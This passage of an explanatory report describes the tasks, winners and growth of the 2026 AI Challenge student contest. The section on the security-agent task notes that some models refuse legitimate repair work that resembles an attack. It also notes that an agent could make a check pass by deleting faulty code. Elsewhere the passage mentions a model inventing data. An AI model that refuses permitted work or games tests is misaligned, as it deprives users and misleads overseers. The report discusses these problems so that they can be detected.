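If the surface is closed, with no gap through which water could leak out, every edge borders exactly two triangles. The cube passes this test. Its 12 triangles have 12 × 3 = 36 sides, and 18 edges with two triangles each also make 36. Now remove one triangle. The remaining 11 have 33 sides. Fifteen edges still border two triangles, but the three edges around the gap border only one:

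15 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 33.

A program can run the test without identifying the shape. It counts how many triangles share each edge and lists the edges whose count is not two. An edge with a count of one lies on the rim of a hole, while a count of three or more means that several sheets of surface meet along that edge, as when someone has left an extra wall inside the object.

A mesh can pass the edge-count check and still have triangles that face the wrong way. Every triangle has a front and a back, which the file records through the order of its vertices. If the corners of the cube's top face are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, its two triangles can be written as (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 4). The first runs along the shared diagonal from 3 to 1 and the second from 1 to 3. In a sound mesh, neighbouring triangles always run along their shared edge in opposite directions. If the second triangle were (1, 4, 3),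 it would face inwards, and software that draws only the fronts of triangles would show a hole there. The edge counts would stay the same, but a program that also compares directions would find the fault.

If one corner of the cube is pushed through the far side and out again, the cube still passes both tests, because every triangle keeps the same neighbours. The surface now passes through itself, which a program can detect only by checking whether triangles cut across each other. Other objects, such as a chair with a melted leg, have flawless geometry but the wrong shape. The edge test can also report a hole that the artist intended, because a leaf or a flag in a video game is often a single open sheet.

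Fixed rules therefore cover only part of the task. Tan and Liu say that in repair, too, traditional rules and manual adjustment are slow and don't carry over to complex defects. They use a *graph neural network*, which suits a mesh because it passes numbers along the edges. The network starts with a few numbers for each vertex, such as its position, and repeatedly updates them using those of neighbouring vertices. After several rounds, each vertex's numbers contain some information about the shape of the surface around it. Tan and Liu combine this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward. Their system goes beyond Sber's brief, which requires only detection.

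Another common approach is to classify pictures of the object. A program draws the mesh from, say, 12 directions and passes the pictures through an image encoder. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then uses the encoder's output to decide whether the object has a defect. Kirill Korenkov, who won the task as an individual, probably did something like this. In Metro's press release on the results, *Конкурс AI Challenge 2026 объединил ещё больше молодых ИИ-талантов* (2026), he says he chose the task because he had hardly touched 3D modelling before. He also says he learned about ensembles and worked for the first time with DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, and it accepts pictures, not meshes, so some step in his program must have supplied them.

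An *ensemble* combines the verdicts of several models. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 ≈ 90%.

In practice the models' mistakes overlap, so the gain is smaller. Using models that represent the object differently helps. The past entrant who described his search tool to ITMO credited much of its strength to an encoder that processed each engineering model both as images and as a *point cloud*, a large set of points. Points sampled from the whole surface, including interior walls, could reveal an extra wall that no outside view shows.

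Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,619 AI-generated meshes with human ratings of their geometry and of how well they matched the descriptions they were made from. They then had vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, rate the same meshes. They found that the way a model encoded the 3D object visually was a key factor in how closely its ratings agreed with people's. When they retrained only the visual part of a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, it substantially outperformed the existing models they tested. In July, several of the same researchers published *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-grained defects that compares different ways of setting up such a judge. A student with little time would probably do better to work on the camera angles and the encoder before trying a bigger classifier.

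### A flat's area from its floor plan

DOM.RF Technologies belongs to DOM.RF, the Russian state's housing development company. Its task concerned property listings, where the area given in the text sometimes differs from the one on the floor plan. School students had to teach a program to read the area from the image of the plan and compare it with the listing, so that moderators would not have to check each one. *ИИ для недвижимости* (Тетерин, 2026) describes the entrants' algorithms as doing both.

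Many plans have the areas printed on them. Text-recognition software can find the numbers, but it is hard to tell what each one means, because a plan may show the area of each room, the total area, the lengths of the walls and the number of the flat. Adding up the room areas helps. If the rooms are 18.2, 12.4, 9.6, 4.1 and 7.7 square metres, they add up to 52.0, so a printed "52.0" is almost certainly the total. If the software misreads 12.4 as 72.4, the sum becomes 112.0, and the mistake is detectable because this no longer matches the printed total.

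When the plan shows no areas, the program has to calculate them. A neural network first labels every pixel as room, wall or outside, which is called *segmentation*. The program then needs a scale. If a wall marked as 4 metres long spans 200 pixels, each pixel is 2 centimetres wide and covers 0.0004 square metres, so a flat with 130,000 room pixels has an area of 52 square metres.

A small percentage error in the scale roughly doubles in the area, because area depends on the square of the scale. If the program measures the wall as 198 pixels, a 1% error, it calculates the flat's area as about 53.1 square metres, which is 2% too large. A listing that gives 53 would then appear almost exactly right, although it is off by one square metre. The program has to allow some tolerance, and setting it involves the same trade-off between precision and recall as in "Validator", because a narrow tolerance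 sends moderators many correct listings and a wide one lets real errors through.

Balconies cause a different problem because Russian developers often sell new flats by a "reduced" area that includes 30% of the balcony. A flat with 50 square metres indoors and a 4-square-metre balcony can correctly be listed as 50 + 0.3 × 4 = 51.2 square metres in one document and 50 in another. A program that measured the plan perfectly would still raise a false alarm unless it accounted for which definition the listing used.

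### Putting damaged pictures back together

For Central University's task, teams of school students had to build a system that assembles a picture from its fragments and removes distortions.

The first problem is a jigsaw puzzle, which in its simplest version has square pieces. Trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical as the number of pieces grows. Nine pieces can fill a three-by-three grid in 362,880 ways, which a computer can check easily, but 16 pieces can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways. The standard method is to compare pieces in pairs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so if two pieces belong side by side, the last column of pixels in the left piece should closely resemble the first column in the right piece. With 16 pieces, all the right way up, there are 16 × 15 = 240 ways to place one to the left of another and 240 ways to place one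 above another. The program scores all 480 pairings, joins the best match first and then continues with the remaining pieces.

This method fails on clear sky because every blue edge fits every other blue edge. One wrong join early on can also displace every piece placed after it. Better programs build several partial arrangements at once and drop those that lead to contradictions. Others use a neural network to judge from the contents of two pieces whether they belong together, which helps when the borders are damaged.

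Training examples for removing distortions from images are easy to make. A programmer takes undamaged pictures, adds blur, noise or scratches by computer, and trains a network to restore the originals. The network will be good at removing the kinds of damage the programmer added, but may fail on others.

The simplest measure of success is the average squared difference between the restored pixels and the true ones, but a network trained on it learns to produce soft, blurry edges. Suppose a pixel near the edge of a dark roof is equally likely, judging from the damaged picture, to have been black (0) or light grey (200). Guessing 0 gives a squared error of either 0 or 40,000, an average of 20,000. Guessing 100 always gives 10,000, so the network learns to choose the middle grey even though it is never correct. Generative models, which invent plausible detail, produce sharper pictures but can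 add things that were not there, such as an extra window on a house.

### Finding hidden AI edits

In the task from MWS AI and VisionLabs, university students had to detect changes, both substantial and barely noticeable, that an AI tool had made to a picture. Such detection is meant as a defence against fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images of people). A criminal might, for example, replace the face on a photographed identity document.

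A detector can look for traces that the eye misses. A camera's sensor leaves faint noise across the whole picture, and an AI tool that repaints one area replaces the noise there with something smoother or more regular. Saving a photograph as a JPEG also leaves marks, because the format compresses the picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels. A repainted area may have been compressed fewer times than its surroundings. A typical detector uses a neural network that takes in both the picture and a filtered copy that brings out the noise. The network is trained on pairs of originals and edited versions, and can either classify the whole picture or mark the pixels that were likely edited.

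Marking pixels brings back the trouble with accuracy. In a photograph of a million pixels, an edit to one eye might change 1,000, and a program that declares every picture untouched would be right about 99.9% of them. Contests often use *intersection over union* instead, which divides the area that the program correctly marked by the total area that is either marked or truly edited. If the program marks 1,200 pixels and 800 of them belong to the edit, the result is

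800 / (1,200 + 1,000 − 800) ≈ 0.57.

Its precision and recall are 0.67 and 0.80, the same as the first complaint program's, so its F1 score would also be 0.73. The two measures rank programs in the same order on a single picture, although 0.57 looks much worse than 0.73.

Detectors tend to do well on the editing tools they trained on and much worse on new ones, whose traces differ. Messaging apps also shrink and recompress pictures, which removes much of the faint evidence of editing. Many phones use AI to sharpen or brighten every photograph, so a detector that reacts to any trace of AI would wrongly flag photos from honest customers.

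False alarms would be the main worry for a bank. Suppose it checks 100,000 customer photographs, of which 100 are fakes, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. The detector would flag 95 fakes and 999 genuine photographs, so only about 9% of the flagged photographs would be fake. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1% for that share to reach half, if the detector still caught 95% of fakes.

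## What did the tasks on language models and AI agents ask for?

Four more of the ten tasks dealt with text or AI agents. Beginners could choose a task on citizens' letters or one on maths homework. One task for School Students concerned medical records, and one for University Students concerned computer security. Only Rostelecom, which set the task on letters, published a detailed description of what it wanted.

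### "Digital Reception": sorting letters or answering them?

The published accounts of Rostelecom's task differ. In an advertisement in АПИ-Урал on 14 July, Rostelecom asked for a program to process citizens' letters to public bodies. The program had to identify the topic, such as housing and utilities, transport, social support or consumer protection, and decide whether the letter was a complaint, an application or a suggestion. It also had to extract the sender's details and other key facts, so that the letter could go to the right specialist. But according to АПИ-Урал's report on the winners, Egor Kulakov, who came second among the Beginners, built a different kind of program, which helps answer citizens' letters by finding the information in documents.

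Sorting was almost certainly the task for the main stage. В городе N described the task that way on 1 July, and so did Фонтанка.ру on 3 September, two weeks before that stage ended. Sorting also suits children who know only Python and the basics of machine learning. Answering from documents was probably the harder version that finalists received in October, since drafting a reply is a natural next step once a program can tell that a letter is about a broken lift. The organisers have not confirmed this, and Kulakov may have added the answers on his own initiative.

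At a programming contest in Nizhny Novgorod, Moscow's competition policy department asked 23 teams for a single program that answers common questions from users of the city's procurement website, identifies the type of each request and sends it to the right support staff, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Прототип ИИ-сервиса для портала поставщиков разработали на хакатоне Tender Hack*.

### Sorting a letter

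Suppose Anna Ivanova writes that the lift in her building has been broken for two weeks and that her mother, who is 80, can't get down from the ninth floor. The simplest way to turn her letter into numbers is to count its words. Every word in the training letters gets a column, and the row for this letter has a 1 under "lift", a 1 under "mother" and a 0 under "bus". Russian nouns change their endings, and "lift" may appear as *лифт*, *лифта* or *лифте*, so programs usually reduce each word to its dictionary form first.

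Training finds a weight for every combination of word and topic, and a letter's score for a topic is the sum of the weights of its words. Say this letter scores 3 for housing, 2 for social support (because of the elderly mother) and 0 for each of the other two topics. The usual way to turn such scores into probabilities is to raise the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divide by the total. The probability of housing is then

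e³ / (e³ + e² + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 20.1 / 29.5 ≈ 68%.

Social support gets 25%, and transport and consumer protection get about 3% each. The program could send the letter to the housing department, or pass it to a person if 68% is below a limit the entrant chose.

A second classifier of the same kind can label the letter as a complaint, an application or a suggestion. A single classifier for both questions would have to distinguish 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. With 600 training letters, it would have an average of 50 examples of each combination, whereas separate classifiers would average 150 per topic and 200 per type of letter.

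Finding the sender's details requires other methods. Telephone numbers and email addresses follow fixed patterns, which a line or two of code can find. Names are harder because a letter may contain several, such as those of the sender, her mother and an official. A common approach is to train a model to label each word as the start of the sender's name, a continuation of it or neither, based on the surrounding words.

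A language model can do the same job by filling in a form, but it may invent a telephone number when the letter has none. The program can catch this by checking that each value on the form occurs in the letter. The check must again allow for Russian endings in names, because official letters usually open with the sender's name in the genitive, as in "from *Ивановой Анны*", while the form needs the nominative, *Иванова Анна*.

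Rostelecom gave the children model documents that it had written to follow the logic of real procedures. This was sensible because real letters to public bodies are full of private details, such as addresses, illnesses and family troubles. But made-up letters tend to be tidier, so a program that sorts them well may still fail on a real letter that covers three complaints in one paragraph.

### Answering from documents

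If Ivanova asks how quickly the building's managers must repair a lift, a language model will produce a fluent answer from what it learned in training. The rule may have changed since then, or the model may simply get it wrong. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, often shortened to RAG, reduces this risk by supplying the relevant documents along with the question. A typical system works like this:

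1. The program cuts the documents into passages of, say, 200 words.
2. An encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, which the program stores.
3. When a letter arrives, the same encoder turns it into a list too.
4. The program compares this list with the stored ones and picks the few closest passages.
5. A language model receives the letter and these passages, with an instruction to answer only from them and to name the passage it used.

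For the comparison, the program can multiply two lists number by number and add up the results. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. If the letter becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on lift repairs becomes (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

A passage on bus passes with the list (−0.6, 0.8) gets −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the program leaves it out.

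Many systems combine an encoder with an older method, which is to search for passages that share words with the letter. A search for "lift" would miss a regulation on "vertical transport equipment", which a good encoder would probably match. But word search is better at finding an exact reference such as "Article 36", because an encoder may give Article 36 and Article 63 almost the same numbers.

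Rostelecom's own group uses this technique. ComNews' *"Цифромед" внедрил ИИ-консультанта на базе RAG-системы для автоматизации служб техподдержки* (2026) reported on 21 October, in the middle of the AI Challenge final, that Rostelecom's medical company had introduced such a system for technical support. It reportedly cut reply times from 5–7 minutes to 30 seconds, but that figure doesn't show how many of the replies were correct.

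Having the right documents does not guarantee good answers. In one track of a 2026 research contest run by IBM, 26 teams built systems to answer questions in a longer conversation using reference documents that the organisers supplied. The winners scored 0.7827, according to Novosibirsk State University's *NSU Team Takes 1st Place in International Computational Linguistics Competition*. This score is a combined measure of quality, not a percentage of correct answers.

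Letters that no document answers need the most careful attention. The cautious approach is to pass them to a person. A program that doesn't do this writes a confident reply based on the closest passage, which may be about an unrelated subject. Entrants can find out which their program does only by including some of these letters in the test data.

### An assistant for maths teachers

Beginners who didn't choose "Digital Reception" worked on a task from T-Bank and T-Education, which wanted an assistant that finds mistakes in pupils' solutions, explains them and speeds up teachers' marking. *ИИ-помощник по математике в «Госуслуги Моя школа» стал доступен по всей стране* (CNews, 2026) reported in November that a similar product, an AI maths helper in a state schools app, had become available throughout Russia.

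A program can easily compare a pupil's final answer with the correct one, but that doesn't help a teacher much. Suppose a pupil has to solve 3(*x* − 2) = 2*x* + 5 and writes:

3*x* − 2 = 2*x* + 5

*x* = 7

A program can locate the mistake by solving each line separately. The original equation gives the correct answer, 11, and both of the pupil's lines give 7, so the pupil made the mistake when writing the first line, by forgetting to multiply the 2 by 3. The next step is correct, and a teacher might give marks for it.

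Ordinary algebra software can do this calculation without errors, so a sensible assistant would use a language model only to turn the pupil's work into equations beforehand and to explain the mistake afterwards. T-Bank didn't specify in its published brief whether the solutions were typed or photographed. Photographs would be harder, because a model may transcribe the pupil's 3*x* − 2 as the correct 3*x* − 6, removing the mistake before the software can find it.

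Solving line by line also misses bad reasoning that happens to give the right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The algebra software accepts this step because the two fractions are equal. A language model might detect the false method, but it might also flag a valid one that was rare in its training data.

The explanations are the hardest part to score, since two good ones may share almost no words. A second language model can grade them against a list of criteria. The 2025 AI Challenge tasks that Astana Hub mentions already included a language-model teacher and an AI judge for the work of an electronic pharmacist. Such a judge's marks need to be compared regularly with human marks, because language models often give higher marks to long, confident answers, which don't suit a 12-year-old who forgot to multiply by 3.

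### Checking medical records against guidelines

Sber's health centre set a task called "Optimising LLM context for assessing medical protocols". LLM stands for large language model, and a "protocol" is probably a doctor's record of an appointment, as is common in Russian medical usage. According to В городе N, the task was meant to make checking medical documents against clinical guidelines more efficient. In Russia, these guidelines are the Ministry of Health's official texts on how to diagnose and treat a condition. Teams had to help an AI system find the information it needed in them.

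A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It might split "unjustified" into "un", "just" and "ified". Russian often needs more tokens than English for the same content, because many models learned their set of tokens mainly from English text. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, and it usually must hold the instructions, the documents and the reply.

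Here is an invented example. A record is 3,000 tokens long and the guideline 60,000, and a clinic wants to run 20 checks, such as whether the doctor ordered the right blood test. If the clinic sends both texts in full with every check, the model has to process

20 × (60,000 + 3,000) = 1,260,000 tokens.

If a program first selects a 1,500-token extract from the guideline for each check, the total is

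20 × (1,500 + 3,000) = 90,000 tokens,

or one fourteenth as many. Both totals leave out the instructions and the replies.

The clinic could also send the guideline once, with all 20 questions in a single request. That takes only 63,000 tokens, fewer than the 20 short requests combined. But the model would have to answer 20 questions about a very long text at once, and models are more likely to overlook details in long inputs. Long inputs also take more computation than their token counts suggest. In the standard design, the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input 14 times as long needs about 14 × 14 = 196 times as many comparisons. The guideline would fit in many current models, whose context windows are well above 63,000 tokens, so the reasons to shorten it are cost, speed and accuracy.

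Choosing the wrong extract can be dangerous. ACE inhibitors, for instance, are common drugs for high blood pressure, but doctors should not give them to pregnant women. If the recommendation to use them is in the treatment chapter and the warning about pregnancy is 40 pages later, a search for "first drug for high blood pressure" may return only the recommendation. The model would then approve the prescription for a pregnant patient, and its answer would match the extract.

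The extract may also contain the phrase "high-risk patients" without the table that defines them, or a dose without the age limit in the footnote. Checking for something the doctor left out is especially hard, because the model needs the complete list of required tests. If the extract stops halfway through that list, an incomplete examination looks complete.

One remedy is to divide the guideline by meaning, so that every recommendation stays with its exceptions and definitions. In *Modular Adaptation of Regulatory Medical Texts*, Frolov, Ermolaeva and colleagues tested a version of this on the Russian guideline for high blood pressure. Practising doctors wrote 45 clinical scenarios, which the researchers divided at random into three groups. The language model received the guideline in modules for one group and the full text for another. If the groups were equal, each had only 15 scenarios,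 and even a difference of 12 good answers against nine could easily be due to chance. Running all 45 scenarios under every condition would have been a stronger test, and was possible because a language model can answer the same scenario several times without remembering it.

The search method and the file format matter too. Mokshin, Bobrova and Zhabitsky compared 16 ways of connecting Sber's GigaChat models to the guideline on allergic rhinitis, varying the model's capacity, the search method and the guideline's format. The guideline was either a PDF or a prepared text in Markdown, a simple format that marks headings and tables. A PDF stores where each character goes on the page, so a program that extracts the text may mix up the columns of a dosage table, an error that no search method can fix.

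The clinic's 20 checks are the same for every patient with the same condition, so a team could select the 20 extracts once and have a doctor read them before the system processes any patient's record. At 1,500 tokens each, the extracts total 30,000 tokens, half the length of the guideline. The doctor would have to repeat the review only when the ministry revises the text. This is less flexible than running a new search for each patient, but a doctor would have checked for the missing warning about pregnancy.

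A fair score for this task would have to combine accuracy with length. An empty extract would win if the health centre counted only tokens, and teams would have no reason to shorten their extracts if it counted only correct verdicts.

Sber is also trying to save space by compressing a text inside the model instead of selecting parts of it. Researchers from Sber, AIRI and the Moscow university Skoltech found a way to detect when this compression starts to lose meaning, according to Skoltech's *Russian researchers have found a way to optimize AI models* (2026). They used it to update GigaChat, which has to retain facts from long conversations with users.

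### A security agent for an unknown model

AIRI asked University Students to build a universal AI agent that could look for weaknesses, analyse code and solve practical security problems without human help. Ivan Kiselev, who worked on the task, told В городе N that the language model had to find hidden data as well as find and fix flaws in code.

"Hidden data" probably means a short code that the organisers hid in a practice system, a common format in security contests. This is easy to score because the agent either produces the right code or doesn't. Scoring a repair requires testing both that the flaw is gone and that the program still works. An agent that removes the flaw by deleting the faulty part of the program would fail the second kind of test.

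AIRI supplied the language model, and the teams wrote the instructions, the tools (for example, to open a file or run the tests) and the software that connects them to the model. That software also controls when the model stops, which is important because a model can repeat the same failed repair until its time runs out.

The teams did not know which model AIRI would use, so even the basic instructions were hard to write. A weaker model may need a detailed plan for every problem, but the same plan may keep a stronger model from using a shorter method. Models also use different formats to call tools, and a request with a misplaced bracket may do nothing. A context window may hold a whole program or only a few files. Some models refuse security work that resembles an attack, even when the aim is to repair the code.

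The table gives an invented example of how this changes a team's choices. It lists the share of practice problems that three models solve with each of two sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, tuned to model A | 90% | 40% | 35% | 55% |
| Short and general | 70% | 65% | 60% | 65% |

A team that knew AIRI would use model A should choose the detailed instructions. Otherwise, the general ones are the better choice, even though the agent scores 20 points lower with them on model A. AIRI's model may be none of the three, so the team could develop its agent on two of them and hold back the third for a final test.

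The reliable parts of such an agent are those that depend least on the model. Software can help both strong and weak models by running the tests after every repair, restoring the old code if a repair breaks something, correcting small formatting errors in the model's requests, and shortening long files to fit the context window.

The small number of sample problems made it difficult to tell whether a change had helped. With five samples, one more success raises the score from 60% to 80%, and a language model can by chance solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Running each problem several times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't add variety. A team can add variety by planting known kinds of flaws in its own correct programs, which also gives it the correct versions for comparison. However, its agent may become good mainly at finding the flaws the team thought of.

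AIRI's conditions make sense because companies often replace their language models, and an agent that works with only one soon needs rebuilding. Using the same model for every entry also keeps a team from winning simply because it could afford a better one.

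## Who took part, who won, and how has the contest grown?

According to В городе N, 9,000 of the 16,000 participants in 2026 came from Russia and 7,000 from other countries. The foreign countries it names are Algeria, Bangladesh, Belarus, China, Ethiopia, France, Germany, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Nepal, the Netherlands and Uzbekistan. If the total of 95 countries includes Russia, the other 94 averaged about 74 participants each. India alone probably had many times that number, which would leave many of the countries with only a handful.

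In August, while registration was still open, *Все флаги в гости. Конкурс AI Challenge заинтересовал молодёжь из 75 стран* (Осипов, 2026) listed India, Indonesia and Kazakhstan as the leading countries after Russia. Indonesia is not among the countries listed once the awards had been made. В городе N lists the most active Russian cities as Moscow, St Petersburg, Novosibirsk, Yekaterinburg, Samara, Kazan, Nizhny Novgorod and Ufa. Oddly, the same eight cities appear in the same order in AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Challenge brought together young AI enthusiasts from around the world* (2025), which is about the previous year's contest.

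Кравченко, in *Более 10 тысяч школьников и студентов уже присоединились к конкурсу AI Challenge*, named the ten cities with the most registrations as of 31 August 2026, which included Tyumen, Krasnodar and Chelyabinsk but not Samara. Samara may have caught up in the last two weeks, or "active" may refer to uploaded solutions instead of registrations. The simplest explanation, though, is that someone updated the 2025 press release without changing the cities.

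Both August reports put the number of participants at more than 10,000, and Кравченко adds that over 5,500 of them were Russian. Registration closed on 15 September, so up to 6,000 people, more than a third of the final total, joined in the last three weeks. The School Students and University Students categories were almost equal in size at the end of August, but no figure is available for the Beginners.

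В городе N reports that girls outnumbered boys two to one among the Beginners and were a majority across the individual tracks. The Beginners may largely account for that overall majority, because they all compete individually. If they made up 40% of individual entrants, for instance, girls would need to be only 39% of the older ones to reach half overall. Its report gives no figure for teams, finalists or winners.

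Girls were much rarer in the final of the All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest for school and college students. Two of its 60 finalists in 2026 were girls, according to Агентство «Москва». The two contests may attract different children. But the AI Challenge figure covers everyone who entered, while the Olympiad figure covers only those who got through several rounds, so girls might be just as rare among the AI Challenge finalists.

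### The winners whose names are known

Press reports on the 2026 awards name only four of the winners and mention no winning team or winner from abroad. The contest's website may have a full list, but the press releases don't include one.

Three of the four, named in the regional press release in АПИ-Урал, are from Sverdlovsk region in the Urals. Egor Kulakov, 13, is in the eighth grade at a school in Verkhnyaya Salda. He had studied AI for about two years, took specialised courses, and wants to build robots that help people in daily life. Egor Pokroev, 17, and Makar Rastrepenin are from Yekaterinburg. The release doesn't give Rastrepenin's age, and it is unclear whether he entered alone or in a team. The fourth, Kirill Korenkov, won with his program for finding defects in 3D models.

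The report in В городе N has a headline about participants from Nizhny Novgorod but names no local winner. It quotes only one entrant, Ivan Kiselev, who worked on the security agent, and doesn't call him a winner. It also doesn't name the youngest winner, who was 10.

Kulakov told АПИ-Урал that he got to know entrants from India and the Netherlands, so foreign students evidently got far enough to meet the Russian winners. If foreign students had won individual prizes in proportion to their share of the field, they would have taken seven of the 16. Regional Russian press releases name no foreign students, which is weak evidence that none won an individual prize.

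Earlier contests had foreign winners. Egyptian Gazette's *Kids contest AI Challenge winners receive their prizes* (2024) reported winners from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada that year. Astana Hub profiled Vadim Mazhitov and Daniil Kikimov, two schoolboys from Karaganda, Kazakhstan, who won an early contest with a program that writes school exercises to suit a student's preferences.

ITMO's reports on its own students are the best source of names for 2024 and 2025. The table combines those names with others from the press.

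| Year | Winner | Task set by | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Egor Kulakov | Rostelecom | 2nd, Beginners |
| 2026 | Egor Pokroev | VK | 3rd, School Students, individual |
| 2026 | Makar Rastrepenin | DOM.RF Technologies | 3rd |
| 2026 | Kirill Korenkov | Sber AI | individual winner |
| 2025 | 12,5 Squad (Alexander Smirnov, Alexey Shaturin) | Sber AI | 1st |
| 2025 | Oatmeal Cookies Ambassadors (Alexey Korobov, Timur Sarvarov) | Sber AI | 2nd |
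| 2025 | MISS x alpha beta gamma stroke (with Timur Ionov) | Sber's health centre | 1st |
| 2025 | Wassup! (with Egor Andreasyan) | Sber's health centre | 3rd |
| 2025 | Sota (Daniil Antonov, Artem Mazur) | Rosatom | 3rd |
| 2025 | The Boys (with Konstantin Sigalov) | Central University | 3rd |
| 2025 | Diniyar Murtashin | AIRI | 1st, School Students, individual |
| 2024 | O2 (Alexander Smirnov, Nikita Iltyakov) | T-Bank | 1st |
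| 2024 | MLшарики 2.0 (with Andrey Alekhin) | Samolet | 1st |
| 2024 | Baby Udis (Valery and Roman Tamrazov) | Sber AI | 3rd |
| 2024 | minions (Danil Karpov, Anton Epifanov) | Severstal | 3rd |
| 2024 | logistic depression (Ivan Vyakhirev, Mikhail Shperling) | SberEducation | 3rd |
| 2024 | Oleg Zamkov | not reported | 2nd, Beginners |

Six of the 12 winning teams in 2025 had at least one member from ITMO. That is a large share for one university in a contest with entrants from 75 countries, and it suggests that the strongest competitors come from a small group. The 2024 results also suggest this. Five ITMO teams won that year, and all of them had names beginning with RASCAR, which probably means that they belonged to one club or trained together, although ITMO doesn't explain the name.

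Some of these students keep coming back. Smirnov won in both years with different partners. A team called "Minions" won the medical task in 2023, according to JBKlutse's *Sber is accepting entries for international children’s contest AI Challenge*, and may be the same team as the "minions" of 2024. Two other 2023 winners, Makar Baderko and Semyon Epanov, helped Sber's investment unit write a task for the following year's contest on predicting share prices an hour ahead.

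### From AIIJC to AI Challenge

The contest began in January 2021 as the AI International Junior Contest (AIIJC), and its website address still uses those initials. Sberbank (2021) invited schoolchildren to compete in one of ten areas, including robotics, medicine, finance and unmanned aircraft. Under the original timetable reported by Computer Weekly, entrants would solve problems online from 15 February, teams would work on a company's task from 15 April to 1 July, and 50 teams would travel to Moscow for the final late in the year.

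The organisers seem to have extended the application deadline. In mid-July, Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development was still inviting applications until the end of the month, with a prize fund of 13 million rubles (*Registration for the International AI Contest for children*, 2021). By the end of June, the contest had entrants from some 80 countries, according to RUSSOFT's *Russian digital majors invite children from across the world to AI contest* (2021). The largest groups came from Russia, India, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Bangladesh.

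According to Astana Hub, more than 25,000 people took part in the contest that the two boys from Karaganda won, and 120 reached the final, where they had one week for their last task. This was probably the first contest. Astana Hub gives no date, but it uses the AIIJC name, and 120 finalists would fit the plan for 50 teams. The 2026 contest had fewer participants, at 16,000, so it did not set a record.

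| Year | Participants | Countries | Solutions | Winners | Oldest age allowed | Prize fund (million rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 25,000 | about 80 | – | – | – | 13 |
| 2023 | – | 47 | over 2,300 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 8,500 | 65 | – | 18 teams, 26 individuals | 17 | 17 |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 75 | 30,000 | 12 teams, 18 individuals | 25 | 15.6 |
| 2026 | 16,000 | 95 | over 44,000 | 12 teams, 16 individuals | 25 | 15.6 |

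The organisers' later announcements give a running total but no separate figures for 2022, and a dash marks other gaps. More than 36,000 children had taken part from the start of the contest to the spring of 2024, according to IT News Africa's *Sber Welcoming Entries for the Global Kids’ AI Competition* (2024). If 25,000 of them entered in 2021, only about 11,000 took part in 2022 and 2023 together.

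The contest shrank sharply after its first year and then grew again. The number of countries fell too, from about 80 to 47. The organisers haven't given a reason for the drop. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the Western sanctions on Sberbank that followed, may have put off some foreign schools and families. The organisers may also have advertised less after the launch.

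In 2024 the contest was still only for under-18s, but it had three tracks and 16 tasks. Dagestan's education ministry circulated the full list of tasks. Beginners, aged up to 13, had five, such as finding signs of nervous disease in sleep recordings or tracking farm animals on video. They needed only school mathematics and computing, and the organisers promised to teach them programming during the contest. By 2026, Beginners had to know some Python before they started.

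Teams of up to five, called "Researchers", had six harder tasks, including one on counting steel pipes in a photograph. The third track, "Creative", required no programming. Its entrants used AI tools to make a line of branded merchandise, music for a restaurant, a virtual office of the future, a video clip, or a film lasting between ten seconds and ten minutes.

In 2024, 18 teams won prizes across six team tasks, which is consistent with three prizes per task. At that rate, the ten individual tasks would have produced 30 winners, but there were only 26. The organisers apparently don't always award every place, and they may have left two places unawarded in 2026.

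In 2025 the contest admitted university students up to age 25 for the first time, dropped the Creative track, and reduced the number of tasks to ten. The new entrants included Timur Ionov, a PhD student according to ITMO, whose team came first on the task from Sber's health centre. Admitting university students also allowed earlier winners such as Smirnov to continue after leaving school.

The wider age range may account for most of the growth since 2024. Suppose that the School Students and University Students categories remained equal in size until registration closed in 2026, and that there were 2,000 Beginners. Each of the older categories would then have had

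(16,000 − 2,000) / 2 = 7,000 participants.

Beginners and School Students together would total 9,000, compared with 8,500 under-18s in 2024, or 10,000 if there were 4,000 Beginners. Either way, school-age participation would have grown modestly in two years but would still be well under half its 2021 level.

### How many people did the work?

From 2025 to 2026 the number of participants rose by 60%, the number of countries by 27% and the number of solutions by about 47%. The published figures give an average of 3.0 solutions per participant in 2025 and 2.75 in 2026, but they are too rough to show whether the newcomers were less committed. If Sber rounded the figures to the nearest thousand, the true average could be anything from 2.8 to 3.2 for 2025 and from 2.7 to 2.9 for 2026, so it may not have changed.

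"Participant" most likely means someone who registered, whether or not they uploaded a solution. On 26 August 2026, Осипов wrote that more than 10,000 school and university students had registered. Five days later, Кравченко gave the same number as "taking part". Egyptian Gazette reported that the 2024 results also ranked countries by "registered participants".

The 2023 figures support this reading. JBKlutse reports that entrants formed 251 teams that year and produced more than 2,300 solutions. If the limit was five members per team, as in 2024, the teams had at most 1,255 people. The running total leaves about 11,000 participants for 2022 and 2023 combined, or 5,500 a year if they split evenly. On that estimate, fewer than a quarter of the 2023 participants joined a team, and there seems to have been no individual track for the rest.

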